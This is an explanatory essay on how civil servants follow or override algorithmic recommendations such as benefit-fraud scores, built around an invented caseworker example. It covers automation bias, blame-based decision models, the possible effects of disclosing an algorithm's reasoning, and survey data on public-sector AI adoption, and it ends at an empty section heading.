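# How civil servants use algorithmic recommendations, and whether disclosing the algorithm's reasoning changes what they do

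## Officials, recommendations and disclosure: the basic terms

Many public agencies now give their staff algorithmic recommendations, which are scores, flags, rankings or proposed decisions that software produces for an official who makes the final decision. For example, a benefits office may use software to score applications for fraud risk, and a judge may see a figure for the chance that a defendant will reoffend. The officials who receive these recommendations are mostly street-level bureaucrats, the usual term in public administration research for public employees who decide individual cases and deal directly with the people affected.

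Agencies keep officials in the process partly to catch the software's mistakes. Whether officials do catch them is an empirical question, and so is whether they do it better, as many hope, when they or the public can see how the algorithm reaches its output. Researchers have borrowed their terms from psychology, computer science and law, and they use some of them loosely, so an invented example helps to define them.

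### A flagged file

A caseworker in a city benefits office opens an application for social assistance from a house painter who has run out of work. The software displays a score of 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the words "investigation advised", but gives no reasons. The office has chosen to flag every application that scores above 0.70.

Three months of bank statements, a lease and a note of a phone call appear further down. The statements include two deposits of 400 euros with no description. In the phone note, which a colleague typed a week earlier, the painter explains that his sister lent him the rent. A letter from her confirms it. The software processes the bank data but has no access to the note or the letter.

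The caseworker can pass the file to the enforcement team, whose investigators may visit the painter's home and demand more records, or she can process the application in the ordinary way. Processing it would be an override, a decision that departs from the recommendation. Either choice would be lawful on these facts, and this freedom to choose among lawful decisions in a particular case is called discretion. In *Just like I thought*, an experiment with Dutch police officers, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) explain that people value discretion because it lets an official use local knowledge and sympathy that no general rule contains, but distrust it because it also allows prejudice and arbitrariness. Scoring software appeals to agencies partly as a way to limit the arbitrariness.

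Each month a team leader rereads a sample of closed files and asks about any in which a caseworker departed from the flag. If the painter objects, an appeals panel and then a court may also review his file. Felt accountability is the caseworker's expectation that she will have to justify her decision to someone who can reward or punish her for it. In this office it pushes her toward following the flag, since nobody asks her to explain a flag she followed. Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner (2021) write in *Computer Says No* that staff usually remain responsible for decisions they make with such software, though they seldom had any say in introducing it.

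Real offices work much like this. The Municipality of Amsterdam built an algorithm called Smart Check to help caseworkers decide whether to investigate an application for social assistance. In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for an advance on a first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), an employee reviews all available, relevant information for each request the model rates as high risk, then approves or declines it.

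The painter's 0.81 could come from either of two kinds of software. In a rule-based system, people write the rules themselves, for example that an undescribed deposit above 250 euros adds a certain amount to the score and a missing payslip adds another. A machine-learned system derives its weights from past cases, here old files that investigators had marked as correct or incorrect, and scores the painter by his statistical resemblance to them. The Municipality of Rotterdam used a learned model until the start of 2022, rebuilding it every year on fresh investigation results and calling in the benefit recipients with the highest scores. The difference matters for disclosure because a caseworker who is told a written rule can judge whether it makes sense for a painter who lives on irregular income, while a learned weight may have no reason behind it that anyone wrote down. Learned weights also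 carry over the habits, good or bad, of the staff who produced the old files.

Both fixed-rule systems and systems that learn can advise, decide, or do both. One municipal system in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms follows fixed rules and does not learn. It checks wage data, then either offsets the income against a person's benefit automatically, which is full automation, or refers the case to an employee to decide. Even a purely advisory system settles some things by itself, because it influences which cases people examine closely. In the invented office, an application that scores 0.40 goes into the ordinary pile, and nobody takes a second look at it unless a caseworker happens to notice something.

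### Four tendencies

Automation bias is undue deference to an automated system, either despite contrary evidence or without looking for any. Selten and colleagues adopt the standard psychological definition, which describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In the painter's file, the caseworker would show automation bias if she found the sister's letter convincing but still referred him because the score is 0.81, or if she referred him without scrolling down as far as the letter. Adensamer and colleagues define a related idea, complacency, as a failure to monitor a system closely enough. Complacency can also occur when a system gives no advice but should have. The caseworker would be complacent if she passed the next application because it carried no flag, when it contained payslips from an employer the applicant did not declare.

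Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm even where using it would give better decisions. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which studied people choosing between a statistical model's forecasts and less accurate human ones, and found that they were more likely to reject the model after seeing it err. Suppose investigators clear a pensioner whom the software had scored at 0.90, and the caseworker then ignores the flag on every later file. She is averse if the flags are right more often than she is. MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* defines the term more loosely, as any reluctance to accept algorithmic recommendations, conscious or unconscious. That definition also covers an official who is rightly wary of a bad model, so the narrower one is more useful, although applying it requires knowing how good the algorithm and the official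 each are.

Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person being judged. For example, an algorithm flags a painter with a foreign surname, and a caseworker has heard colleagues say that people like him work off the books. She follows the flag. The next day she finds a reason to override the same score on a near-identical file with a local surname.

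Confirmation bias is broader than selective adherence. It means giving more weight to information that agrees with what one already thinks, including one's professional judgment. After fifteen years in the job, the caseworker believes that self-employed tradesmen under-report cash. She takes a score of 0.81 as corroboration and skims the letter. If the score had been 0.20, she would have assumed the software had missed something and referred him anyway. A stereotype is also a prior belief, so selective adherence could be treated as a special case of confirmation bias. The two are still worth distinguishing, because a belief that comes from long experience may be accurate, and a preference for advice that confirms it does not necessarily disadvantage one group of citizens.

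In the painter's file, three of these tendencies could each lead to a referral, as could ordinary caution about two odd deposits. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a single decision what caused it. They need comparisons that change only one thing, such as whether the same advice comes from a human expert or from software, which surname appears with the same score, or whether the score matches or contradicts the official's first opinion.

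### What an agency can disclose, and to whom

The caseworker's screen shows only a number. A local explanation would add why the algorithm gave this score: two undescribed deposits and no payslips raised it, and nine years at one address lowered it. Selten and colleagues favour explanations that are also contrastive, which here would show why the software advised investigation rather than ordinary processing. A global explanation describes how the algorithm works in general, including its data, factors and weights. The office might provide this as a two-page sheet at a training session.

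The two kinds of explanation help with different errors. Only the local explanation would show the caseworker that the score rested on the deposits that the sister's letter accounts for. The global sheet could show her that the software does not use letters, which would give her a reason to read them in every file, but it would not show her that this flag was wrong.

Neither explains why the city scores applicants at all. A justification for using the system covers its purpose, its legal basis and the reasons for choosing it over other ways of working. The Municipality of Amsterdam justified Smart Check by saying that it wanted to put fewer eligible residents through an unpleasant investigation and to keep assistance affordable. An official could accept those aims without knowing how the software calculates a score, or understand the calculation and still think it wrong to score applicants.

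Who receives an explanation matters as much as what it contains. Disclosure to officials means showing the algorithm's logic or reasons to the person who uses it. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the algorithm in Smart Check's pilot, which ran from April to August 2023, showed which data led to the advice to investigate. The same local explanation may have a different effect if it goes to the team leader, because she can then ask why a caseworker followed a flag that the letter had already addressed. The caseworker would have to justify following the advice as well as overriding it.

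The painter can hardly contest a flag he has never heard of, but he also needs to know the reason for the decision, which may differ from the reason for the score. The caseworker might have referred him because of something in the lease that the software never processed. In that case, a local explanation given alone could mislead him about his own case even if it describes the algorithm accurately.

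Public disclosure, in the broad sense, makes an algorithm's existence, logic or results visible to citizens, courts, journalists or oversight bodies. The simplest form is a register entry. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* states that the system is a machine-learned classifier, gives its purpose and names the team that owns it. Such an entry cannot explain why a particular claimant's request scored high. It can change what caseworkers do only indirectly, if people read it and then question the department.

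### Measuring reliance

Suppose the office's records contain 100 recent flags, and caseworkers followed 95 of them. This doesn't show whether the staff are rubber-stamping or whether the software is good. The caseworkers could have judged every file carefully and happened to agree with the software, or they could have followed the flags without reading anything.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who decide with algorithmic advice and found that several common measures do not account for whether the advice was right. One is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the advice. Another is the switch fraction, the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. Measuring trust is not a substitute for measuring reliance, because trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour. For example, a caseworker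 with a tight deadline may follow a system she distrusts. Agencies presumably want appropriate reliance, which means following the algorithm when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, worked out how following and overriding an algorithm's recommendations relate to accuracy. Their scheme can be applied to an invented example in which an official makes 100 decisions about whether to investigate, and the algorithm is right in 80 of them. The official first decides without explanations of the recommendations, then decides a comparable set of cases with them.

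| What the official does | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a right recommendation | 60 | 72 |
| Overrides a right recommendation | 20 | 8 |
| Follows a wrong recommendation | 10 | 14 |
| Overrides a wrong recommendation | 10 | 6 |
| Total followed | 70 | 86 |
| Total correct | 70 | 78 |

Correct decisions are the right recommendations the official follows plus the wrong ones she overrides, so accuracy rises from 70 to 78. An agency could truthfully announce that explanations improved decisions, even though the official now adopts 14 of the algorithm's errors, up from 10. Accuracy still rises because she overrides good advice 12 fewer times, which outweighs the 4 extra errors.

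To test whether the explanations taught her to tell good advice from bad, we can use a benchmark from Schoeffer and colleagues, an official who cannot tell the difference and follows a fixed share of recommendations at random. If the algorithm is right with probability *p* and this benchmark official follows a share *a*, her expected accuracy is *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*). With *p* at 0.8, following 70 per cent at random gives 62 correct decisions in 100, and following 86 per cent gives 71.6. That is a gain of 9.6 points without any better judgment, more than the 8 the real official gained. Another measure suggests that her judgment did improve, since 6 of her 14 overrides are now correct, against 10 of 30 before. The safest reading is that she follows more recommendations, and that any improvement in her judgment is small and depends on the measure. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports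 a similarly ambiguous result, in which explanations raised adherence to correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent but produced no measurable change in how often people overrode incorrect advice.

In the table's example, letting the algorithm decide every case would have produced 80 correct decisions, more than the official made in either condition. Final accuracy equals the algorithm's accuracy plus the correct overrides minus the wrong ones, so the official raises accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are right. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. The explanations prevented 12 wrong overrides but led the official to adopt 4 more of the algorithm's errors, so they would have done more harm than good if adopting an error were more than three times as harmful as wrongly overriding the algorithm.

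Two finer measures start from the decision a person made before seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when their first decision was wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first decision when it was right and the advice is wrong. Both leave out cases where the first decision already matched the advice because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance from them. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a decision both before and after the advice. Schoeffer and colleagues object that many workplaces have no such first decision to record. Asking for one may also anchor people to it.

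The benefits office is a workplace of that kind, since the caseworker sees the score at the top of the screen when she opens a file. Its records are also incomplete, because investigators find out whether a flag was right only when she follows it. If she overrides the flag on the painter's file, the office may never learn what an investigation would have found.

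## What theory predicts about officials and disclosure

Suppose the caseworkers in the invented benefits office follow nearly every flag. They may be avoiding the work of reading each file, or they may read everything and still trust the software more than themselves. They may also expect trouble if they override a flag and turn out to be wrong. The effect of disclosure depends on which explanation applies. Listing reasons beside the score will do little to change the decisions of a caseworker who mainly fears her team leader. A more lenient team leader could ease that fear, but would do little to change how a caseworker who doesn't read the files makes decisions.

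### Saved effort and trust in the machine

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, separate the effort explanation from the trust explanation by whether the person looked at the contrary evidence. They call automation bias weak when the person never looked, which resembles negligence, and strong when the person looked but followed the cue anyway, placing the software's judgment above their own.

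The effort explanation comes largely from laboratory work by the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right, but they followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 directives that the gauges contradicted. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events that the aid failed to announce, while the unaided students missed only 0.18. Overall, though, students with the aid did better, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, against 84 without it.

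Skitka then tested whether such people ignore the gauges or read them and discount them. She gave participants written scenarios that showed the computer's advice alongside the gauge readings and stated how reliable each was. The preference for the computer disappeared, and people generally followed whichever source was more reliable. She concluded that the students in the simulator had mostly not looked at the gauges. If officials behave the same way, disclosure should help when it puts the contrary evidence in front of them, and a general reminder to check should achieve little. This fits another of her simulator experiments, in which neither an instruction to verify every directive nor the word "Verify" on the screen reduced errors. Teaching people about the tendency to over-rely on such aids reduced the number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they missed just as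 many events that the computer didn't announce.

The scenarios also showed that when one source recommended action and the other recommended doing nothing, people tended to follow the one recommending action, especially if inaction looked dangerous. Because fraud flags are prompts to act, officials might follow them more readily than low scores, even if they give software's advice no special weight.

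Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, give trust a larger role. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, they treat both complacency and automation bias as responses to excessive trust in a system. Skitka's first experiment gives this view some support, because students who believed more strongly that the aid made them accurate also tended to follow more of its wrong directives (a correlation of 0.59). In later work, Skitka and her co-authors judged this link fairly weak. They suggested that belief matters most when contrary information is easy to get, and that effort matters most when it is hard to get. If so, trust and effort could each explain what officials do in different offices, or even with different documents in one file.

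Parasuraman and Manzey also found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. Workload therefore matters, partly for reasons of fairness. Jovchevski and colleagues would not count an error as automation bias if the person had an unreasonable amount of work. Adensamer and colleagues point out that employers who introduce support software expect staff to decide faster and also to check its suggestions. A caseworker with three minutes per file may skip the letter for lack of time, whatever she thinks of the software.

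### Wanting a particular answer

The theories so far predict that officials will defer to good and bad advice alike, whatever it recommends, but motivated reasoning predicts that they will be more selective. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes people who want to be accurate from people who want to reach a particular conclusion. The latter search their memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion, usually without noticing that the search is one-sided. But they need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if they can't construct one, they often give up the conclusion.

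A local explanation lists both what raised a score and what lowered it. The caseworker who suspects self-employed tradesmen could therefore use it to justify either following the score or rejecting it. Kunda's theory thus suggests that explanations could make officials more likely to follow advice they like and less likely to follow advice they dislike. The total number of recommendations they follow might not change.

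Kunda acknowledges an old objection that most findings of this kind can be explained without motives. People may find a conclusion more plausible because of what they already believe. To show that motives influence an official's conclusion, a researcher would have to change what the official wants without changing her evidence, for instance by giving her a monthly target for referrals.

Kunda also reviews experiments on people who wanted to be accurate, often because they expected to justify their judgments. They relied less on ethnic stereotypes when grading essays, and first impressions swayed them less. But this expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the information. In some experiments it backfired, because people who expected to justify a prediction about someone paid more attention to details with no predictive value. Similarly, a conscientious official who reads a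 long explanation listing many weak factors could take them all seriously and end up with a middling view of a clear case.

### Who feels responsible, and who holds the discretion

In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer", which lets people distance themselves from what they do to others. People tend to make less effort in groups, and Cummings thinks they may treat the computer as another member of the group and pass responsibility to it. She draws on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which 70 per cent of participants refused to give electric shocks to a person they could see, but only 35 per cent refused when the person was out of sight. Skitka's students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility also obeyed more wrong directives (a correlation of 0.66), which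 fits Cummings's idea but does not establish whether the feeling or the obedience came first.

Cummings was writing mainly about weapons, a very different setting from a benefits office. We can still use her argument to predict that staff who see only files will defer to algorithmic recommendations more than staff who meet the claimants, even with the same software and workload.

Scholars of public administration tend to explain officials' behavior by their working conditions rather than their psychology. Michael Lipsky, in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), argued that officials with too many cases and ambiguous goals develop routines to cope, and that these routines in effect become the policy that citizens experience. On this view, a caseworker will use a score in whatever way helps her manage her workload. She may follow flags to clear a backlog, or work around them if each referral creates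 an hour of paperwork.

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis (2002) argued that automation can take this freedom away from front-line officials. They described large Dutch agencies in which officials first began working through screens and then largely stopped making individual decisions, leaving the important choices to the people who design the systems. In the invented office, the person who set the cutoff at 0.70 made a choice that affects every applicant. Adensamer and colleagues call the prejudice of individual officials "retail bias" and the prejudice built into a shared system "wholesale bias", because a shared system can affect far more people.

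Others doubt that digital tools change discretion in only one direction. Peter André Busch and Helle Zinner Henriksen (2018) reviewed research on these tools in front-line work and found that they tended to strengthen democratic and ethical values such as equal treatment, but generally not professional judgment or relationships with citizens. Justin Bullock (2019) expected the outcome to depend on the task, with software taking over routine decisions and people keeping the more complex and uncertain ones.

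This disagreement affects who should receive an explanation. If caseworkers still hold real discretion, showing them the reasons for each score could change their decisions. If designers now hold that discretion, disclosure would have to reach someone who can question the cutoff and the choice of data. One sign that caseworkers still have discretion would be that similar files with similar scores have different outcomes depending on who handles them.

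### A recommendation that changes the cost of being wrong

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models the fear of overriding mathematically. In the model, an agency designs an algorithm and an official makes the decision. The algorithm uses patterns from past cases, but the official has information it lacks, such as the sister's letter. The agency and the official want the same outcomes, but being wrong is worse for the official if she departed from the recommendation.

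In a simplified model, let *p* be the official's estimate of the probability of fraud after she has read the file and seen the recommendation, *c*₁ the loss from investigating an innocent person, and *c*₂ the loss from missing a fraud. The expected loss is (1 − *p*)*c*₁ if she investigates and *pc*₂ if she doesn't. She should investigate when *pc*₂ is larger, which means when *p* exceeds *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 1/2.

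If any error made against the recommendation also carries a blame penalty of 1, the threshold for investigating depends on the recommendation. After a flag, missing a fraud carries a total penalty of 2 and investigating an innocent person still carries 1, so the threshold falls to 1/3. After a clearance (a recommendation not to investigate), the penalties reverse and the threshold rises to 2/3.

Suppose the official handles one flagged file and one cleared file, and puts the probability of fraud at *p* = 0.4 for each. Without the blame cost she would investigate neither. With it she investigates the flagged claimant, because 0.4 is above 1/3, but not the cleared one. The flag changes her decision even though *p* already includes what she learned from it about fraud. Her expected cost of leaving the flagged claimant alone is 0.8, against 0.6 for investigating. The agency does not share the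 blame, so its expected cost of leaving the claimant alone is only 0.4.

A recommendation in this model therefore helps by informing the official and does harm by moving her threshold. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that higher blame costs never make officials follow recommendations less often and never reduce the agency's losses. The harm occurs mainly in doubtful cases. If the sister's letter convinces the caseworker that the painter is innocent, *p* is close to zero and she overrides the flag regardless. In the worst case, blame is heavy, the algorithm has much less information than the official, and the agency would do better to give no recommendation.

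The blame may be uneven. McLaughlin and Spiess observe that a judge who jails a harmless defendant may face no scrutiny, because nobody sees how that person would have behaved if released. Similarly, the team leader in the invented office asks only about departures from flags, so the thresholds become 1/3 after a flag and 1/2 after a clearance, and the office investigates too many people.

The extra penalty could also be purely psychological. People tend to feel losses from a reference point more strongly than equal gains. If the recommendation sets that point, and losses weigh twice as much as gains, the official in the example decides exactly as if she faced a blame penalty of 1. Officials could then defer too much even if their agency abolished its audits.

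Cummings's moral buffer can produce the same numbers, although she does not put it in mathematical form. Suppose the official feels only half the cost of a wrong investigation when the software advised it. The official's threshold after a flag is then 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or 1/3 again. Nobody could tell from her decisions alone whether she fears blame for overriding the software or feels excused when she follows it. The remedies would differ, because a promise not to punish honest overrides would help an official who fears blame but not one who feels excused.

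McLaughlin and Spiess also consider an official who faces a burden every time she departs from a recommendation, even when she is right to do so. She may follow a recommendation that she knows is mistaken. Some real rules resemble this. De Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022) write in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* that judges in American courts that use risk scores may ignore the score but should justify doing so. Clear-cut cases would distinguish the two versions, because the prospect of blame for errors doesn't affect an official who is certain she is right, but having to fill in a form for every override can still deter her.

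The conclusion that recommendations do harm by moving the threshold depends on the official and the agency otherwise agreeing on where it should be. If a caseworker dislikes investigations so much that she would hardly ever order one, pressure to follow flags may bring her closer to what the agency wants. Where the official and the agency do agree, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding the recommendation, or even the risk score, in borderline cases. This can improve decisions if the official feels pressure to follow recommendations, but without that pressure, withholding the score would only remove useful information.

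### What disclosure could change

At best, an explanation helps the official spot errors, as a local explanation could in the painter's file. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making*, model software that points out the most relevant features of a case, because a recommended action alone may not let people use their private information well. In their model the official sees only the highlighted features, so the choice of features matters a great deal. They find that designs suited to a sophisticated decision-maker are not robust and are often infeasible to compute. They expect real officials to be a mixture of sophisticated and naive.

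An explanation may also persuade people whether or not the advice is right. De Bruijn and colleagues trace explainable AI to researchers in the early 1990s who thought that people would find a computer's advice more acceptable if it came with reasons. Acceptance is useful when the advice is good, but a fluent account of the two deposits could make the caseworker more confident in a flag that the letter has already answered. De Bruijn and colleagues add that transparency can lower trust as well as raise it, for example when the reasons look foolish to someone who knows the work.

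Officials often have to record the reasons for their decisions, and they can copy sentences from an algorithm's explanation. Kunda's theory suggests that they will copy the ones that support the decision they already favoured. Having these sentences to copy could change what officials decide even if their trust in the software stays the same. For example, a caseworker might refer more tradesmen because the referral form now takes her only a minute to complete.

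Explanations also take time to read. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites research in which people relied on algorithms more when they had to decide quickly, and evidence that people misjudge when their own knowledge is worth more than the algorithm's. If the caseworker spends one of her three minutes on the explanation, she has less time for the letter. Shortening the explanation may not be enough to solve this. In an experiment with AI-written analysis, *From Text to Trust* (2025) found that people made better decisions when shown the most informative passages than when shown the same number of passages chosen by other methods.

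Disclosure can also teach officials how to change a score, as it appears to have done in Colombia. From 1994, Colombian municipalities interviewed households for a Census of the Poor, and a formula turned the answers into a poverty score between 0 and 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could receive subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) found that after municipal officials learned the formula, some time after July 1997, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores at exactly 47. Most recorded scores still matched the recorded answers, which suggests that people had changed the answers rather than the score itself. National household surveys, in which nobody stood to gain from a low score, showed no such break.

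The break was larger where mayoral elections were close, which points to politicians seeking votes, and some evidence suggests it was smaller where more people read newspapers. Camacho and Conover note that claimants, interviewers and data-entry staff could also have altered answers. The Colombian score alone determined eligibility, so an official who wanted a different result had to change the inputs. A caseworker who can override the software has less need to change inputs, but she may prefer to because it draws less attention. Her office would then record high agreement with the software even though she had chosen the outcome. Some changes would be honest. For example, if she learns that deposits with no description raise the score, she might accurately describe one as "loan from sister".

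Finally, disclosure can change the blame for an override. In the worked example, an explanation that lets the caseworker show why the flag was wrong might cut that blame from 1 to 0.25. Her threshold after a flag would rise from 1/3 to about 0.44, and she would no longer investigate the claimant at 0.4. An explanation that made the flag look authoritative and doubled the blame would lower the threshold to 1/4. Disclosure to a team leader or the public could also attach blame to wrongly following a flag. If that blame equalled the blame for wrong overrides, the threshold would return to 1/2. This assumes that officials respond to outside scrutiny, and the early evidence is mixed. Cummings cites an experiment in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer automation errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found no significant effect when they made pilots accountable, although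 pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more.

### Telling the predictions apart

The table sets out what each of these effects would do to an official's decisions if it worked alone.

| Effect of disclosure | Right recommendations | Wrong recommendations | Distinguishing observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps spot errors | Followed as often or more | Followed less | The benefit disappears if the explanation leaves out the faulty input |
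| Persuades | Followed more | Followed more | Reasons with no useful content work almost as well |
| Supplies a justification | Depends on the official's first opinion | Depends on the official's first opinion | The effect grows when officials must write down reasons |
| Adds reading | Probably followed more | Probably followed more | The effect grows with caseload, and officials open fewer other documents |
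| Reveals how inputs change the score | Fewer overrides | Fewer overrides | Officials edit inputs, and scores gather just beyond the cutoff |
| Lowers blame for overrides | Followed less | Followed less | The effect is largest in doubtful cases and disappears if nobody reviews decisions |
| Raises blame for overrides | Followed more | Followed more | The same as for lower blame |

Four of the seven rows predict that officials will follow more recommendations, or override fewer, whether the recommendations are right or wrong. So if an agency's override rate falls after it introduces explanations, the agency can't tell from that figure whether its staff have been persuaded, are short of time, are editing the inputs or are afraid. Researchers need recommendations they know are wrong, which are easier to arrange in an experiment than in a working office. They also need a record of what officials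 opened before deciding, to distinguish a caseworker who missed the letter from one who read it and deferred anyway.

Several effects can also cancel each other out. The explanation may show the caseworker why the painter's flag is weak, but her team leader may also see it and read it as a list of warnings she chose to ignore. She would then recognise the error more easily but be more reluctant to override the flag, so a study that counted only her overrides might find no effect.

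## Surveys of civil servants' willingness to adopt algorithms

In the invented benefits office, a manager chose the software that shows the caseworker a score, and she did not ask for it. Researchers have surveyed both managers and staff about whether they want AI at work, for which tasks and why. Since 2023 they have also counted how many officials already use AI, often before their agency has made any decision about it.

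### Support rather than decisions

*AI adoption in public administration* describes an experiment on how willing public managers are to implement AI for internal management, and how willing other public employees are to accept it. Respondents were generally sceptical. They preferred AI that supports a human decision to AI that shares the decision or makes it alone, and they were more hesitant about AI in practices that need interpersonal skill than in technical ones. Managers were slightly more willing to implement AI than employees were to accept it, mainly for the technical practices.

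The gap between the groups is small, so it does not suggest that managers routinely force AI on hostile staff. But the employees were considering software for managing organisations like their own, which could end up assessing them. Their position is therefore closer to the house painter's than to the caseworker's, and people may be less worried about software that scores somebody else.

*Digital transformation toward AI-augmented public administration* (Ahn and Chen, 2022) examines the reasons behind such attitudes, using a survey of US government employees conducted before ChatGPT existed. Employees supported AI more if they thought it made work efficient and effective, expected it to assist human workers rather than compete with them, or believed it would benefit humanity. Support also varied with their views on whether AI could ever make ethical judgments. Past experience with some form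 of AI was strongly associated with greater support.

Officials seem most worried about fairness when their decisions affect poor people. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public workers in Britain, the United States, South Africa and seven EU countries. Nearly 70 per cent of staff in social welfare and housing were concerned about bias in AI systems, compared with about 50 per cent in technology and digital services. Welfare and housing staff also used AI least, at 53 per cent, compared with 93 per cent in technology and digital services. Concern about bias may have put them off, or their work may offer fewer uses for AI.

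### How many officials already use AI

Most recent surveys concern generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text or images. *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, 2024) gives an early figure for Britain. In the United States, Oliver Giesecke of the Hoover Institution surveyed civil servants in 2024, and the polling company Gallup has tracked AI use since 2023, as Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026*, which Google sponsored, covers countries the other surveys don't, such as Japan, Brazil and India.

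| Source | Survey date | Respondents | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 2023 | 938 British professionals in education, health, social work and emergency services | Actively uses generative AI | 22% |
| Hoover Institution | 2024 | Over 1,000 civil servants in 12 US states | Uses generative AI for work tasks | 25% |
| Esnaashari and colleagues | March 2025 | 999 public workers in Britain | Has used generative AI at work, now or in the past | 55% |
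| Esnaashari and colleagues | March 2025 | 568 in the EU | As above | 65% |
| Esnaashari and colleagues | March 2025 | 950 in the United States | As above | 70% |
| Esnaashari and colleagues | March 2025 | 845 in South Africa | As above | 84% |
| Makridis | Last quarter of 2025 | US public-sector employees | Uses any AI at least a few times a year | 43% |
| Public First | Published February 2026 | 3,335 public servants in 10 countries | Uses AI | 74% |

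In the two American surveys from 2025, Gallup's figure was 43 per cent and Esnaashari and colleagues' was 70 per cent, even though Gallup asked later and counted every kind of AI, both of which should have raised its figure. Some of the difference arises because Esnaashari and colleagues included former users, but most of it probably comes from who answered. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and did not weight the results to match the workforce. They warn that people recruited this way may be unusually comfortable with digital tools.

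The lower figure seems more reliable for the United States. ICMA, an association of local government managers, cites a survey of 2,000 public employees in which nearly half used AI tools at work. In the Korean city of Gwangju, 47.7 per cent of officials surveyed in spring 2025 said they used generative AI in their work, according to The Asia Business Daily's *47.7% of Employees Apply Generative AI to Their Work*.

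The upward trend in AI use is much less doubtful than the level of use. Gallup's figure for US public employees was 17 per cent in the second quarter of 2023 and 28 per cent a year later. The British figure rose from 22 to 55 per cent, but the two surveys are harder to compare because the later one covered more professions and counted people who had stopped using AI. Those people made up only 11 per cent of the whole 2025 sample, so they cannot account for most of the 33-point increase.

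### Use without permission

Individual use of AI is much more common than official adoption. In the EU countries that Esnaashari and colleagues covered, 19 per cent of respondents said their organisation had adopted AI, compared with 32 per cent in the United States, 36 per cent in Britain and just over half in South Africa. KPMG's *Half of public servants turn to AI raising risks* (2025) found that half of the Canadian public servants who use AI at work rely on publicly available tools.

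These gaps do not measure forbidden use, since an agency can tolerate a chatbot it never bought. Many officials do not know what their agency allows. Giesecke found that 51 per cent did not know whether their organisation had a policy on generative AI. *51% of Public Workers New to AI, InnovateUS Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes answers from more than 106,000 people about to take courses with InnovateUS, which trains American public employees. About half had never used generative AI, and 19 per cent of those were unsure whether they were allowed to.

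Public First reports that, among enthusiastic AI users in workplaces with poor access to approved tools, 64 per cent use personal logins and 70 per cent use AI for work without their manager knowing. These figures cannot be generalised to the average official, and the share of all officials who break a rule by using AI remains unknown.

Disclosure is harder when civil servants use algorithms without their employer's knowledge. Suppose the caseworker uses her personal chatbot account to summarize the painter's file, and the summary omits the sister's letter. The chatbot has influenced her decision much as a flag would, but the city doesn't know she used it, so it can't explain the tool to the painter or list it in a public register.

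### Chatbots and scoring systems

Officials mostly use generative AI for paperwork. More than 70 per cent of the users that Esnaashari and colleagues surveyed wrote emails with it, and over half used it to review documents or write reports. In every profession, they used it least for direct work with the public. Officials in Goyang, another Korean city, wanted similar help. The Asia Business Daily's *Goyang City Confirms Need for "AI Assistant"* reports demand of 93 per cent for answering questions about laws and internal rules and 91 per cent for drafting documents. A wrong answer about a rule could change a decision about a citizen, even if everyone involved regards the task as administrative.

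AI use varies among street-level bureaucrats. In Giesecke's survey, 71 per cent of higher education staff used generative AI, but among judicial staff, social workers, corrections officers and police the share ranged from 13 per cent to zero. Esnaashari and colleagues found that 71 per cent of front-line workers used AI, compared with 64 per cent of other staff. However, the front-line group probably included many teachers, and education, which made up a third of the sample, had one of the highest rates of use.

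Esnaashari and colleagues asked separately about decision-support AI, and far fewer people had used it: 25 per cent in Britain, 26 per cent in the EU and 32 per cent in the United States, though 62 per cent in South Africa. In social welfare and housing, 19 per cent had used it.

Even that figure is unreliable, because the definition of decision-support AI that Esnaashari and colleagues print refers to medical decisions and gives identifying a medical condition as an example. A benefits officer who works with a fraud score every day could reasonably have said that she did not use such AI. She might also not know that a model produced the score. The headline rates of AI use therefore provide very little information about how many officials receive algorithmic recommendations.

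### Does understanding make officials more willing?

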